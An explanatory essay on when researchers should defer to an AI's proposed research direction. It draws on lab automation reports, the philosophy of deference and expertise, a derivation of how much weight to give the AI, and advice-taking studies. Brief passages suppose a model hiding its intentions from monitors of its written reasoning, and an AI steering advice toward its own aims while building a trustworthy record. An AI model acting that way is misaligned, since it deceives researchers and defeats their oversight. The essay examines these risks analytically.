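# When a human researcher should defer to an AI's proposed research direction

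## What does it mean to defer to an AI about what to research?

To defer is to let another's judgement replace or outweigh one's own, wholly or in part, because of who or what it comes from. AI systems now search the literature, write code, run experiments and analyse data, and they also propose what to study next. A researcher who receives such a proposal has to decide how much it should count against their own view. Patients face the same problem with doctors, and students with supervisors, because the adviser may well know better but they can check only part of the reasoning.

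A researcher defers to an AI when they act on its claim because they trust the AI, rather than because they have checked the claim. Suppose an AI tells a researcher that another group ran their planned study two years ago. If the researcher drops the plan without looking for the paper, they have deferred. If they drop it after finding and reading the paper, they have learned from the AI but not deferred to it, since the paper would have changed their mind whoever had mentioned it. Most real cases fall somewhere between, because people check some of an argument and take the rest on trust.

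### What counts as a research direction

A research direction is a choice of problem and general approach that commits weeks or more of work. One direction in AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, is to catch a language model's misbehaviour by monitoring the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Within that direction, a researcher might run an experiment, such as deleting one paragraph of the reasoning to see whether the answer changes. Deleting text and comparing answers is a method, which could also be used on quite different problems. A finding that the answer changed in a third of cases would be a result.

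The differences determine how much a researcher has to take on trust. A proposed experiment may take an afternoon, so running it is often the easiest way to judge it. A finished result comes with data and code that others can inspect, and once a computer proof checker has verified a mathematical proof, it hardly matters who wrote it. A researcher has to judge a direction before there are any results or proofs to check, and no checker can confirm that a problem is worth half a year of work.

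OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how the company's staff use AI, makes a similar distinction. It uses a taxonomy from the research institute Epoch AI that divides AI research into six phases: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. "Decide" covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. A research direction falls mostly under "decide" but overlaps somewhat with "design", which includes research ideas.

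Suppose a researcher has six months of staff time and computing, enough for one project. They prefer direction H, which is to monitor a model's written reasoning. An AI system that has read the group's notes and the published literature recommends direction A, which is to look for signs of misbehaviour in the model's internal activity, the numbers it computes while producing text. The AI's case for A has no obvious mistakes, but after reading it twice, the researcher still thinks H is the better bet.

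### Four roles for the AI

An AI can enter this decision at several points, and the researcher hands over something different at each.

An AI can suggest a research direction the researcher had never thought of, which the researcher then weighs as they would an idea from a student. This takes almost no deference, so long as the researcher also brings ideas of their own. It takes more when the AI's list is the only list, because a direction the AI leaves out is never considered and nobody notices that it is missing.

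Letting an AI rank directions requires more trust. If it sorts 200 candidates and the researcher reads only the top five, the AI has in effect rejected the other 195. If it ranks only H and A, the researcher sees both and can ask why A came first. They may accept the AI's estimates (for example, that A is more novel but also more expensive) and still prefer H because they care more about cost.

A researcher who starts on the AI's chosen direction without weighing the alternatives accepts its estimate of how promising each direction is, and its view of how much a small chance of a large discovery is worth compared with a good chance of a modest one. *AI in Science*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, treats human judgement as indispensable for trade-offs, particularly where data are sparse. But this is a premise of its analysis, so the paper can't show whether an AI could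 make them well. It also describes AI's contribution as uneven across the stages of research: strong in design aids such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and subtler in tools that generate questions.

The last role is deciding when to stop. Suppose the researcher chose H after all, and in week nine the AI advises abandoning it. This advice is easier to check than the original proposal because there are now data. But if AI agents ran the experiments and wrote the summaries, the researcher depends on AI for both the evidence and the advice. Mistakes in this role also tend to stay hidden, since nobody learns what an abandoned project would have found.

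A group does not have to defer to the same extent in all four. It could welcome every candidate the AI suggests and still let only humans decide whether to stop.

### Degrees of deference

Deference also varies in strength, and a researcher can defer partially without changing which direction they choose. Suppose the researcher's own probability that A would turn out better than H is 0.3, and the AI's is 0.8. If the researcher moves a fraction *w* of the way towards the AI, their new probability is 0.3 + 0.5*w*. Moving a tenth of the way gives 0.35, and moving halfway gives 0.55. A researcher who just wants whichever direction is more likely to be better will switch to A once *w* passes 0.4. Someone who gives the AI's opinion a weight of 0.39 will therefore spend the six months on H, just as they would if they ignored it.

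The researcher could defer less completely by spending the first two weeks on a small pilot test of A before committing the remaining time. Or they could defer on only one part of the question, such as how much computing each direction needs, and keep their own view on the other parts.

How much a researcher should defer depends on how good the AI's advice is compared with their own judgement, and they can defer too much or too little. Over-reliance means following advice that is worse than one's own judgement. Suppose the researcher knows that their group tried something close to A last year, found the internal signals too noisy to use and never wrote it up. The AI cannot know this, but the researcher starts on A anyway, assuming the AI has taken it into account. A common source of such errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice without enough checking and to discount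 evidence against it.

Under-reliance means rejecting advice that is better than one's own judgement. Suppose the AI forecast the computing costs of the group's last twenty projects, and its forecasts were closer than the researcher's for seventeen of them. It now warns that H will exhaust the budget in month four, and the researcher dismisses the warning because it came from software.

Calibrated reliance means relying on an adviser as much as its accuracy on that kind of question warrants. The same researcher would accept the AI's cost forecast because of its record on those seventeen projects, but would give much less weight to its opinion that H is unimportant, because it has no comparable record of judging importance.

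These definitions concern the quality of the judgements when they were made. A direction can fail even though the advice to take it was sound, and a researcher who ignores good advice sometimes gets lucky. The outcome of one project is therefore weak evidence of whether the researcher relied on the AI too much or too little.

### Why the question is now practical

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", which it describes as a system that works under people's direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November it published a second post under the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026), on where its agents do well and badly. Udinmwen (2026) reports the main figures in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Without human help, the agents complete 46%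 of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations in which a model learns, but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a finished model.

The 46% is good evidence that agents can do much of the short-range work inside a project, and it bears indirectly on the choice of research directions. OpenAI points out that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. If choosing problems is one of those tasks, more of what a lab achieves will depend on which problems it chooses.

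The figure is not evidence of how well agents choose research directions, because someone had already decided what each task was for before an agent received it, and a task of two to four hours is far smaller than a direction. Even on four-to-eight-hour tasks, people intervened at least once in over half of those that succeeded in the six months before the September post. We also can't safely infer skill at choosing directions from skill at something else. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes AI capabilities as "jagged", with systems that excel at some hard tasks and fail at simpler ones. The gap between the agents' record on training runs and on inference code is an example from a single company's research. Likewise, an agent that writes poor inference code might still be a good judge of which problems to work on.

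OpenAI says that people set the research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce. But the amount of planning text is a poor guide to its influence, because a researcher who acts on a five-word suggestion like "Drop H and pursue A" can redirect six months of work.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked at this by asking who leads the work. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes, among other things, a measure of how much AI research and development AI itself performs. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), staff drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then looked into how people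 carry out each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned a level of automation, from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while humans only supervise. By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but Claude ran none of it with full autonomy.

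A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is a large change in who carries out research, even allowing for the fact that Claude did the grading and may misjudge its own part. But the percentage doesn't measure who chooses the research directions. On this scale, leading a task starts from a high-level prompt, and whoever wrote the prompt may already have made the important choice. A group might choose a direction only twice a year, with hundreds of tasks in between, so people could keep making every such choice while Claude's share of the work climbed to 80%. Claude could also come to make most of these choices with hardly any effect on the percentage. For the question of deference, the 90% may matter more, because researchers who collaborate with an AI on nearly everything will usually have its opinions about what to do next.

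Outside evidence fits this picture of AI as a close assistant. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examined Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with around 80% of the acceleration, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The website Globaia's summary of the findings says that the speedup comes mainly from AI helping researchers, and that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. These estimates are loose, since Lorica gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration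 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. But if AI contributes mostly by assisting people, then people still decide many times a day what to do with its suggestions.

In an experiment that comes closer to the choice of what to research, Anthropic researchers took difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's proposed next step with the one a human had picked. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Everyday research is largely a chain of such decisions, as the article notes, so the result is relevant to research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results. But a next step takes the direction as given,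 and a team can make sensible decisions for six months on a problem that was never worth the time.

### Why this is harder than following a route planner

Many people already defer to software about which route to take. A driver who prefers the coast road but lets a route planner send them inland usually makes the right choice. The driver finds out within the hour whether the trip went smoothly. Other drivers take the coast road the same morning, so the planner's makers can compare the two routes. Nearly everyone who asks for the fastest route also means the same thing by it.

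The researcher choosing between H and A has none of these advantages. Six months may be enough to show whether A works at all, but it can take years to learn whether it mattered. By then the developer will probably have replaced the model that recommended A, and even clear evidence about the quality of the old model's advice may not tell us much about its successor's. This makes it hard to build an up-to-date track record of the kind that justifies trust in a route planner.

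The researcher also can't compare the result with what the other direction would have produced. If they pursue A and get a respectable but minor paper, H might have led to a breakthrough or to nothing, and there is no second researcher with the same skills and budget who pursued H. Results depend on who does the work, too. Someone who took up A against their own inclination may give up on it sooner than someone who believed in it, and the AI's advice will then look worse than it was.

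Which direction is better also depends on which outcomes matter more. Suppose H would probably give developers a usable monitoring tool within a year. A would probably give them nothing for several years, but could be vital if later models learn to keep their intentions out of what they write. The researcher and the AI might agree on all these probabilities and still recommend different directions, because one cares more about present harms and the other about possible later ones. The AI's accuracy about the facts would then give the researcher no reason to adopt its priorities.

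## When is it rational to defer, and how far?

Philosophers usually describe complete deference in terms of probabilities. A person treats an adviser as an expert on a question if, on learning that the adviser gives a claim a probability of *x*, they would give it a probability of *x* too. If the researcher treats the AI as an expert on whether A would turn out better than H, and learns that the AI gives this a probability of 0.8, they move from 0.3 to 0.8 and give their earlier view no weight.

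The expert doesn't have to be a person. Pettigrew and Titelbaum's *Deference Done Right* also lists objective chances and one's own future opinions among the experts that people might defer to. So an AI can qualify as an expert even if we don't know whether it has beliefs.

### More information or better judgement

In *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), the philosopher Ned Hall separates two reasons for treating someone as an expert: they may have more information, or they may be better at working out what a given body of information supports. An AI that has read every paper on the internal activity of language models has more information than the researcher, who can remove much of that advantage by asking for the most relevant papers and reading them. An AI that reads the same five papers as the researcher, and sees more clearly what they imply for the next six months of work,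 has better judgement, which it can't pass on by recommending papers.

The difference matters when the researcher knows something the AI doesn't, such as that the group made a failed, unpublished attempt at something close to A. In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) uses "guru" for an adviser whose judgement one trusts completely but who may lack some of one's evidence. One should then believe roughly what one expects the adviser would believe if given that evidence. If the AI's 0.8 would fall to 0.4 if it knew about the failed attempt, a researcher who trusts its judgement completely should settle on 0.4. Predicting how a human adviser would respond to the missing evidence often takes guesswork, whereas a researcher can paste last year's notes into the AI and ask again. This only works for knowledge that someone has written down.

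### Handing over the decision

The simple definition of an expert fails when the expert may be unsure that it is the expert. Suppose a researcher wants to defer to whichever of two models is the better judge, and neither model gives 100% probability to being the better one. The researcher then learns that model 1 is the better judge, but model 1 still gives this a probability of only 70%. The researcher can't adopt all of model 1's opinions without giving up something they know. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021), in *Deference Done Better*, call such experts modest and point out that the simple definition makes it impossible to defer to anyone who might be modest.

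A popular repair is to adopt the opinions that the expert would hold after learning that it is the expert. Dorst and colleagues show that this rule is too weak. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.2 to whichever of two possibilities is true. A person who thinks the two are equally likely satisfies the rule, because anyone who learns exactly what the forecaster thinks, including the forecaster itself, can work out which possibility is true. But if the person let this forecaster place an even-money bet for them, they would lose every time.

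Dorst and colleagues propose instead that a person defers to an expert when they prefer to let the expert make their decisions. This means that, for any decision, they expect to do at least as well using the expert's probabilities as using their own. Modest experts can pass this test. For example, a forecaster might give 0.9 to one possibility whenever it is true, and 0.8 to the other whenever that is true. A person who considers the two possibilities equally likely should let the forecaster make any bet on the matter for them, even though the forecaster is never certain.

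They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call total trust. On learning only that the expert's estimate of some quantity X is at least *t*, one's own estimate should also be at least *t*, for every quantity and every *t*:

E_own(X | E_expert(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

This kind of trust is also equivalent to expecting the expert to be at least as accurate as oneself on every reasonable measure of accuracy. *A global accuracy characterisation of trust* (2023) contains a direct proof of this for all quantities taken together. So for a researcher, asking "would I let this AI decide?" is nearly the same as asking "do I expect it to be more accurate than me?", provided that both questions cover quantities as well as yes-or-no claims.

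That proviso matters for research. Dorst and colleagues describe a person who gives three possible outcomes probabilities of 0.17, 0.56 and 0.27. This person would follow the expert on any yes-or-no claim, so if they learned that the expert was at least 70% confident of something, they would be at least 70% confident too. They are then offered a bet that gains 29 in the first outcome, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third. The expert would take the bet whichever opinions they turned out to hold, but by the person's own probabilities it loses 0.26 on average. A research direction can resemble this bet, with a small chance of a very large gain. A researcher could therefore follow an AI on every question of which direction will probably do better and still have good reason not to let it choose.

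People can also limit this kind of trust to particular questions. In Dorst and colleagues' example, one trusts a weather forecaster about tomorrow's weather but not about whether to throw out last weekend's bananas. Even on the questions where one trusts an adviser, the adviser's probabilities needn't be perfect. *Local trust*, a forum post that builds on their work, describes an adviser, Alice, who is overconfident when she says 75%. Someone who has to choose whether to delegate before hearing her figure can still do better by letting her decide, whatever the payoffs. Total trust depends on all the probabilities the adviser gives above a threshold, taken together, so underconfidence at one level can make up for a little overconfidence at another.

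### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

A researcher who accepts that the AI is the better judge may still have their own reasons for preferring H, and philosophers disagree about what the researcher should do with them. On the pre-emption view, which goes back to Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski, the authority's judgement replaces those reasons. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), a paper on teams of AI agents, describes the choice as one between deferring to an expert's word as authority and integrating it as evidence.

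*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes how this view applies to AI and gives the main argument for it, which is based on track records. If an AI reliably outperforms the researcher, the researcher is most likely to be right by adopting the AI's answer. Giving weight to their own opinion as well would mix in a less reliable judgment and risk making the result worse.

An authority that is usually right can still miss something. The group's failed attempt at A is good evidence, and a researcher who replaces their own reasons with the AI's judgment discards that evidence. Lange thinks AI makes this problem worse, because its general success makes users more likely to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account.

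*Deferring to expertise whilst maintaining autonomy* (Brown, 2024) sets out the pre-emptionists' answer. They argue that authorities are right more often than novices, though not always, so people do better over the long run by following them as a rule. This argument has some force, because a person who allows exceptions must also judge when one applies, and someone with poor research taste may be just as poor at that. But some exceptions are easy to recognise. For example, the researcher can establish whether the AI had access to last year's notes without judging whether A is promising.

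Lackey, Jäger and others hold the total-evidence view, on which the authority's word carries a lot of weight but is added to one's own reasons instead of replacing them. Its main difficulty is double counting. The AI has probably already considered most of the researcher's reasons for H, such as the published successes of monitoring written reasoning, so a researcher who weighs those reasons against the AI's verdict counts them twice. A defender can reply that this only limits how much weight each reason should get, and that the researcher should give further weight only to reasons the AI has not already weighed properly. On the total-evidence view, a researcher with no new reasons and no independent skill should adopt the AI's answer outright, as a pre-emptionist would. The pre-emptionist has no similar way to take the failed attempt into account.

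Lackey also argues that people who live among bad authorities, and have let those authorities replace their own reasons, have no way left to notice that anything is wrong. The same could happen to a researcher whose AI adviser gets worse after an update. Continuing to weigh one's own reasons also preserves the skill of weighing them, which Lange counts as an advantage of the total-evidence view.

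Lange turns the view into a rule. The user should withhold or revisit deference if the question lies outside the AI's validated domain, if there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or if the user has reasons that the AI plausibly did not consider. Otherwise the user should defer. In practice this is close to pre-emption with a list of exceptions, and the exceptions cover nearly every choice between H and A. Hardly anyone has validated an AI for choosing research directions, so the first condition alone would stop most researchers from deferring, without specifying how much weight they should give the AI instead.

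### How to tell whether an adviser is good

All of this assumes that the researcher can tell who the better judge is. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and finds five possible sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Our researcher has worked on the problem and so knows more than Goldman's novice, but has the same sources of evidence.

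A listener may be able to check an argument's premises and see that they support the conclusion. If not, the listener can judge how well each expert argues. If one expert has an answer to every objection and the other doesn't, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman warns that polish and quick replies are poor indicators, since good debaters and well-coached witnesses have both. They are almost worthless as indicators with a language model, which can answer any objection within seconds and usually produce a fluent case for either side. A simple check is to ask a fresh copy of the model to argue for H. If its case for H is just as strong, the strength of its case for A is not evidence that A is better. The researcher then has to rely on the premises alone and check as many of them as possible.

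Agreement from other advisers may add no evidence, even though asking three more models takes only a minute. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule. If a second adviser, Y, agrees with adviser X, that supports X's view only if Y is more likely to agree when X is right than when X is wrong. Otherwise Y's agreement gives no support, even if Y is individually as reliable as X, and even if Y follows X only 80% or 40% of the time.

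Suppose two models each pick the better direction 70% of the time, and directions A and H start out equally likely to be better. If the models' errors are independent and both pick A, the odds in favour of A are (7/3)², or 49 to 9, a probability of 0.84. If the second model always repeats the first, the probability stays at 0.7. Two copies of the same model are close to the second case. Models from different companies may lie in between, because they learned from much of the same text. A colleague's agreement with the AI may also add little if the colleague asked an AI before answering.

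Benchmark scores and outside evaluators' reports are the closest thing an AI has to professional credentials. They give a researcher some reason to defer to it, but only on the kinds of questions those evaluations tested.

As for interests, Goldman cites a 1999 study by Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions 38% of the time, compared with 5% for those sponsored by drug companies. An AI's developer also has products to sell, and it controls the training that shapes the AI's recommendations. A researcher at another organisation should at least notice if the model keeps recommending directions that need a lot of computing from its developer.

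Goldman thinks that track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. In his example, only an astronomer could say in 2000 whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the astronomer was right. It can take a long time to learn whether a research direction was a good choice, but the researcher can check parts of the AI's advice much sooner. If the AI predicts that A's first experiment will take three weeks and that the signal will be visible in small models, the researcher will know within a month whether it was right. Accurate predictions of this kind show that the AI understands how the work will go, but not that it knows which work is important.

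When an expert has no track record, *Evaluating expertise*, another forum post, suggests asking which features of their reasoning would make them accurate. With an AI, a researcher can investigate this by asking the same question fifty times with small changes, which would be impractical with a human adviser. If the recommendation flips when H comes first in the prompt, or when the researcher says that A was their own idea, then it depends on things unrelated to the merits. That instability gives the researcher good grounds to give the recommendation less weight, though a stable answer can still be wrong.

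### When only experts can recognise experts

Outsiders can use a track record only if it includes results they can judge. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, studies fields without such results. Anyone can tell whether a mechanic has fixed a car, but few people can tell a good proof in number theory from nonsense. Nguyen calls fields like number theory subtle. Outsiders can still assess a subtle field if it connects to one with visible results. Most of us can't judge particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and we can see that reactors work. A subtle field with no such connection is a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise other experts. Nguyen's likeliest examples are morality and aesthetics.

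The choice of research directions is almost an island, but outsiders can test some of it. Some directions eventually produce tools that visibly work or fail, and an outsider can compare a cost forecast with the actual cost. But it is mostly other researchers who judge whether a problem was worth choosing, and they use their own research taste to do so. Nguyen uses the term "cognitive swamps" for near-islands like this, where tests exist but are obscure and difficult. High-end finance before the mortgage crash may have been one.

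Nguyen argues that advice can still be useful in such places, because most people who seek it are neither complete novices, who couldn't identify a good adviser, nor perfect experts, who wouldn't need one. A partial expert can recognise someone better than themselves. One of Nguyen's examples is an academic adviser who keeps raising arguments that the student hadn't thought of and, on reflection, finds better than their own. An AI could earn a researcher's trust in the same way. If it has objected to ten of their plans, and they saw on reflection that it was right about eight, they have reason to rate its judgement above their own, even where they can't yet see its point.

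Researchers with bad taste may also choose advisers by their own taste, which will lead them further wrong. Nguyen describes how a runaway echo chamber can form even when nobody is dishonest or lazy. People rely on advisers to check their views, they use those same views to choose the advisers, and nothing independent catches the error. A researcher who tries several models or prompts and keeps the one with "good taste" has met the first two conditions. Whether they meet the third depends on how much their work is tested against results that don't depend on anyone's taste.

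### Deriving the weight

The argument over pre-emption leaves open how much the AI's view should count, but this can be calculated exactly under some simplifying assumptions. Suppose the researcher and the AI each estimate how much better A is than H, in points on an agreed scale, with positive numbers favouring A. Each estimate equals the true difference plus an error, and both sets of errors average zero over many such choices. The typical sizes (standard deviations) of the errors are s_h for the human and s_a for the AI. The correlation between the errors is *r*, which is positive if the two tend to err in the same direction on the same choices.

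If the researcher gives the AI's estimate a weight of *w* and their own a weight of 1 − *w*, the expected squared error of the combined estimate is

(1 − w)²·s_h² + w²·s_a² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s_h·s_a

To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, take the derivative with respect to *w*, set it to zero and solve:

w = (s_h² − r·s_h·s_a) / (s_h² + s_a² − 2r·s_h·s_a)

Suppose the researcher's typical error is 2 points and the AI's is 1.5. The expected squared error is then 4 for the researcher alone and 2.25 for the AI alone.

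| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the AI | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.68 | 1.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.08 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 2.25 |

With independent errors, the best combination is much more accurate than the AI alone, even though the researcher is clearly the worse judge. So the claim that half-measures make things worse is wrong in this case. At a correlation of 0.5, the researcher's opinion barely helps, reducing the error variance only from 2.25 to 2.08. At 0.75, which equals s_a/s_h, it doesn't help at all. The researcher's estimate then behaves like the AI's estimate with extra noise, so pre-emptionists are right in this case.

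When the correlation *r* is above 0.75, the formula gives the AI's estimate a weight of more than 1. At 0.9 the weight is 1.53, which would have the researcher move past the AI's estimate and away from their own. The arithmetic is sound, but it requires more precise knowledge of *r* than anyone choosing between research directions is likely to have, so it makes sense to cap the weight at 1. If the researcher and the AI are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 at any correlation below 1, which fits Elga's view that one should give a peer's conclusions the same weight as one's own.

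Correlation between the researcher's errors and the AI's can change the decision as well as the accuracy. Suppose the researcher thinks H is better by 1 point and the AI estimates that A is better by half a point. With independent errors, the combined estimate of A's advantage is 0.36 × (−1) + 0.64 × 0.5 = −0.04, which slightly favours H. At a correlation of 0.5, the weights are 0.23 and 0.77 and the result is +0.15, which favours A. The researcher should defer more to an AI that shares more of their mistakes, because their opinion can then do less to correct the AI's.

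### One disagreement about H and A

Often the researcher and the AI give only opposing verdicts, not estimates in points. Suppose that A and H are equally likely to be better before anyone gives an opinion, that the researcher picks the better direction 60% of the time and the AI 70%, and that their errors are independent. These accuracies are illustrative.

Out of 100 such choices, the researcher and the AI will both be right in 42 and both be wrong in 12. They will disagree in the other 46, with the researcher right in 18 and the AI right in 28. If the researcher favours H and the AI favours A, the probability that A is better is therefore 28/46, or 0.61. If both favoured A, it would be 42/54, or 0.78.

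In this setting, the AI is more likely to be right whenever it and the researcher disagree, so a researcher who weighs everything will always make the same choice as a pre-emptionist, though their confidence differs. At a confidence of 0.61, the question is open enough that a cheap pilot study could easily be worth more than further argument.

But the researcher's view can make a difference, because people are surer of some opinions than others. Suppose the researcher is right 80% of the time on the choices where they feel most confident, perhaps because they have tried something similar before. If H is such a choice, the probability that A is right after the AI recommends it is 0.14/0.38, or 0.37, and the researcher should stay with H. This works only if their confidence tracks their accuracy, which they can only find out by keeping a record of both.

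### What the calculations assume

The easiest assumption to drop is that A and H start with even odds. If past experience suggests that directions like A beat directions like H only 30% of the time, the same two verdicts give A a 0.40 probability of being the better direction, so the researcher should pursue H. The formula for the weight also leaves out this kind of background knowledge. If most directions turn out to be similar in value, the researcher should move the combined estimate closer to zero, because a large apparent difference is probably partly error.

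Independence matters in the two-verdict case as well. Suppose the researcher is still right 60% of the time and the AI 70%, but they are right together in 52 cases out of 100 and wrong together in 22. They now disagree in only 26 cases, and the AI is right in 18 of these, or 69%. The probability that they are right when they agree falls from 0.78 to 0.70. Researchers can lose this independence by reading the AI's case before they form a view, so they should write down their own judgement first.

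The estimates also have to be unbiased. Suppose the AI overrates A by 1.5 points on average because it favours novel ideas. If the researcher knows this, they can subtract the 1.5 points. If they know the size of the bias but not its direction, the best weight on the AI's estimate, with independent errors, falls from 0.64 to 0.47. In the two-verdict case, an AI that picks A 90% of the time when A is better, and 50% of the time when H is better, still has an overall accuracy of 70%. But because it recommends A so often, the probability that A is better when it does so is only 0.55.

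When an AI scores many directions, the top-scoring one tends to be overrated, even if each score is unbiased. If an AI scores 200 equally good directions with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the top-scoring one will look about 4 points better than it is. A researcher who sees only that direction should discount its score heavily.

Estimating s_h, s_a and *r* requires many past choices on which both judges gave an opinion and the truth later came out. Nobody has much data of this kind for research directions, but the exact weight often matters little. With independent errors, a plain average gives a squared error of 1.56, close to the best possible 1.44. At a correlation of 0.5, a plain average gives 2.31, slightly worse than following the AI alone. A researcher who doesn't know the correct weight but believes that they and the AI are roughly comparable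 won't lose much by averaging the two judgments.

Both calculations also assume that errors of the same size are equally bad. If A beats H by one unit when A is better, but H beats A by two units when H is better, then a 0.61 probability that A is better is not enough to justify choosing A, since 0.61 × 1 is less than 0.39 × 2. The 29-point bet is a more extreme case of the same problem.

Finally, everything so far assumes that the AI is trying to answer the researcher's question. Jäger's definition of an epistemic authority, which Lange adopts, requires that the authority be "able, and prepared" to help a person reach their goals. Greater ability doesn't make up for not being prepared to help. If the researcher wants the direction that most reduces the risk from later models, but the AI is estimating which will produce the most publications, then a more capable AI will estimate publications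 more precisely without reducing the part of its error that comes from answering a different question.

An AI with its own aims could also recommend A regardless of what it has concluded about the merits. In the case with accuracies of 0.6 and 0.7, suppose the researcher thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the AI would have recommended A whichever direction was better. The AI would then recommend A with a probability of 0.8 if A is better and 0.53 if H is better. The ratio of these probabilities, 1.5, exactly cancels the researcher's own lean towards H, so A and H are equally likely to be better. If the researcher is any more suspicious than that, they should keep to H.

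A long record of good advice may not reduce the suspicion that an AI is serving its own aims. If the recommended choices all served both the AI's aims and the researcher's, an AI serving only its own aims would have built the same record. The researcher would need to see what the AI recommends when their aims conflict.

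## How much weight do people give to advice?

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how far people move towards advice. Most of these studies use numerical advice from other people, and they usually find that people move too little. In recent experiments with conversational AI, many people followed advice they should have rejected.

### The judge-adviser experiment

The standard method is the judge-adviser experiment. A participant, the "judge", first estimates some quantity, such as the distance between two cities. The judge then sees an adviser's estimate and gives a final estimate, which may be the same as the first. The adviser can be another participant, an expert or an algorithm, and often supplies only a number. Some experiments pay judges for accuracy.

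The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

Suppose a judge first estimates a distance at 300 km, learns that the adviser's estimate is 500 km, and settles on 380 km. The weight of advice is (380 − 300) / (500 − 300) = 0.4. The weight would be 0 if the judge stayed at 300 km and 1 if the judge switched to 500 km. The weight of advice is the same *w* that determined whether the researcher, who gave A a 0.3 probability of being better than H, would switch to A.

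A meta-analysis of these experiments, covering 346 effect sizes from 129 independent datasets and 17,296 participants, found an average weight of advice of 0.39. The true average may be somewhat lower, because statistical tests suggest that some studies with low weights were never published. Experimenters also usually record a weight of 0 when a judge moves away from the advice, which raises the average a little.

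A researcher who gave the AI's 0.8 this average weight would end up at 0.495 and narrowly stay with H. But few people may give advice the average weight. Judges often either average the two estimates or choose one of them. If six judges in ten ignore the advice and four adopt it completely, the average weight is 0.4, though nobody moved 40% of the way. For a choice between two directions, the size of each group matters more than the average.

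Judges respond to what they know about the adviser. They gave advice a weight of 32% when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral, and 48% when it suggested high quality, as with experts. The gap between low and neutral is small, and the meta-analysis's tests gave conflicting results on whether it is real. People seem to treat an unknown adviser almost as warily as a poor one. The judge's gender, culture and age (within adulthood) made no detectable difference.

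The type of question also mattered, at least when judges had no particular information about the adviser's quality. They gave advice a weight of 35% on questions with a definite answer and 55% on subjective or uncertain ones, such as forecasts of stock prices. The value of a research direction is uncertain, so researchers might give advice about it more weight than the overall average suggests. This is an extrapolation, since the meta-analysis covered only numerical estimates, not choices between different kinds of option.

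### Is it a mistake to discount advice?

If the judge and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the ideal weight on the advice is 0.5, so the typical judge loses accuracy by moving too little. *Social information use and social information waste* (Morin, Jacquet and colleagues, 2021) reviewed five kinds of experimental task and found the same tendency: people made too little use of information from others in 45 studies and too much in four.

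Soll and Mannes (2011), in *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, found that participants averaged when combining two other people's estimates but often ignored advice when revising their own, despite identical feedback about how accurate past judgements had been. This suggests that people don't ignore advice just because they fail to realise how well averaging works.

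Judges may give their own estimate extra weight because they know the reasons for it but not the reasons for the adviser's, an explanation *Seeking advice* credits to the psychologist Yaniv. They may also think too highly of their own ability. Soll and Mannes tested both explanations and found that neither adequately accounted for the extra weight. A researcher who has thought about H for months and read the case for A twice also knows the reasons for H better. But the researcher can question the AI, whereas most judges see only a number.

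Discounting advice may also be sensible. In the thesis chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context*, Jaquiery argues that people bring to the laboratory a caution that serves them well elsewhere, where advisers may be careless, hard to understand or self-interested. To test whether such caution could be beneficial, Jaquiery simulated populations of 1,000 agents over 100 generations. Each agent made 60 estimates and combined each one with another agent's advice. Agents with smaller errors had more offspring, which inherited the weight their parent gave to advice, with occasional small changes.

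When advice was honest, the agents did best by giving it the same weight as their own estimates. But if advisers gave a deliberately extreme answer in just 0.6–0.9% of cases, the agents evolved to put 70–80% of the weight on their own estimates, much as people do in many experiments. Advice with about 30% more random error than the agents' own estimates had a similar effect. The agents also evolved to discount advice somewhat when all the advisers were honest and competent but differed in how strongly they expressed the same level of confidence.

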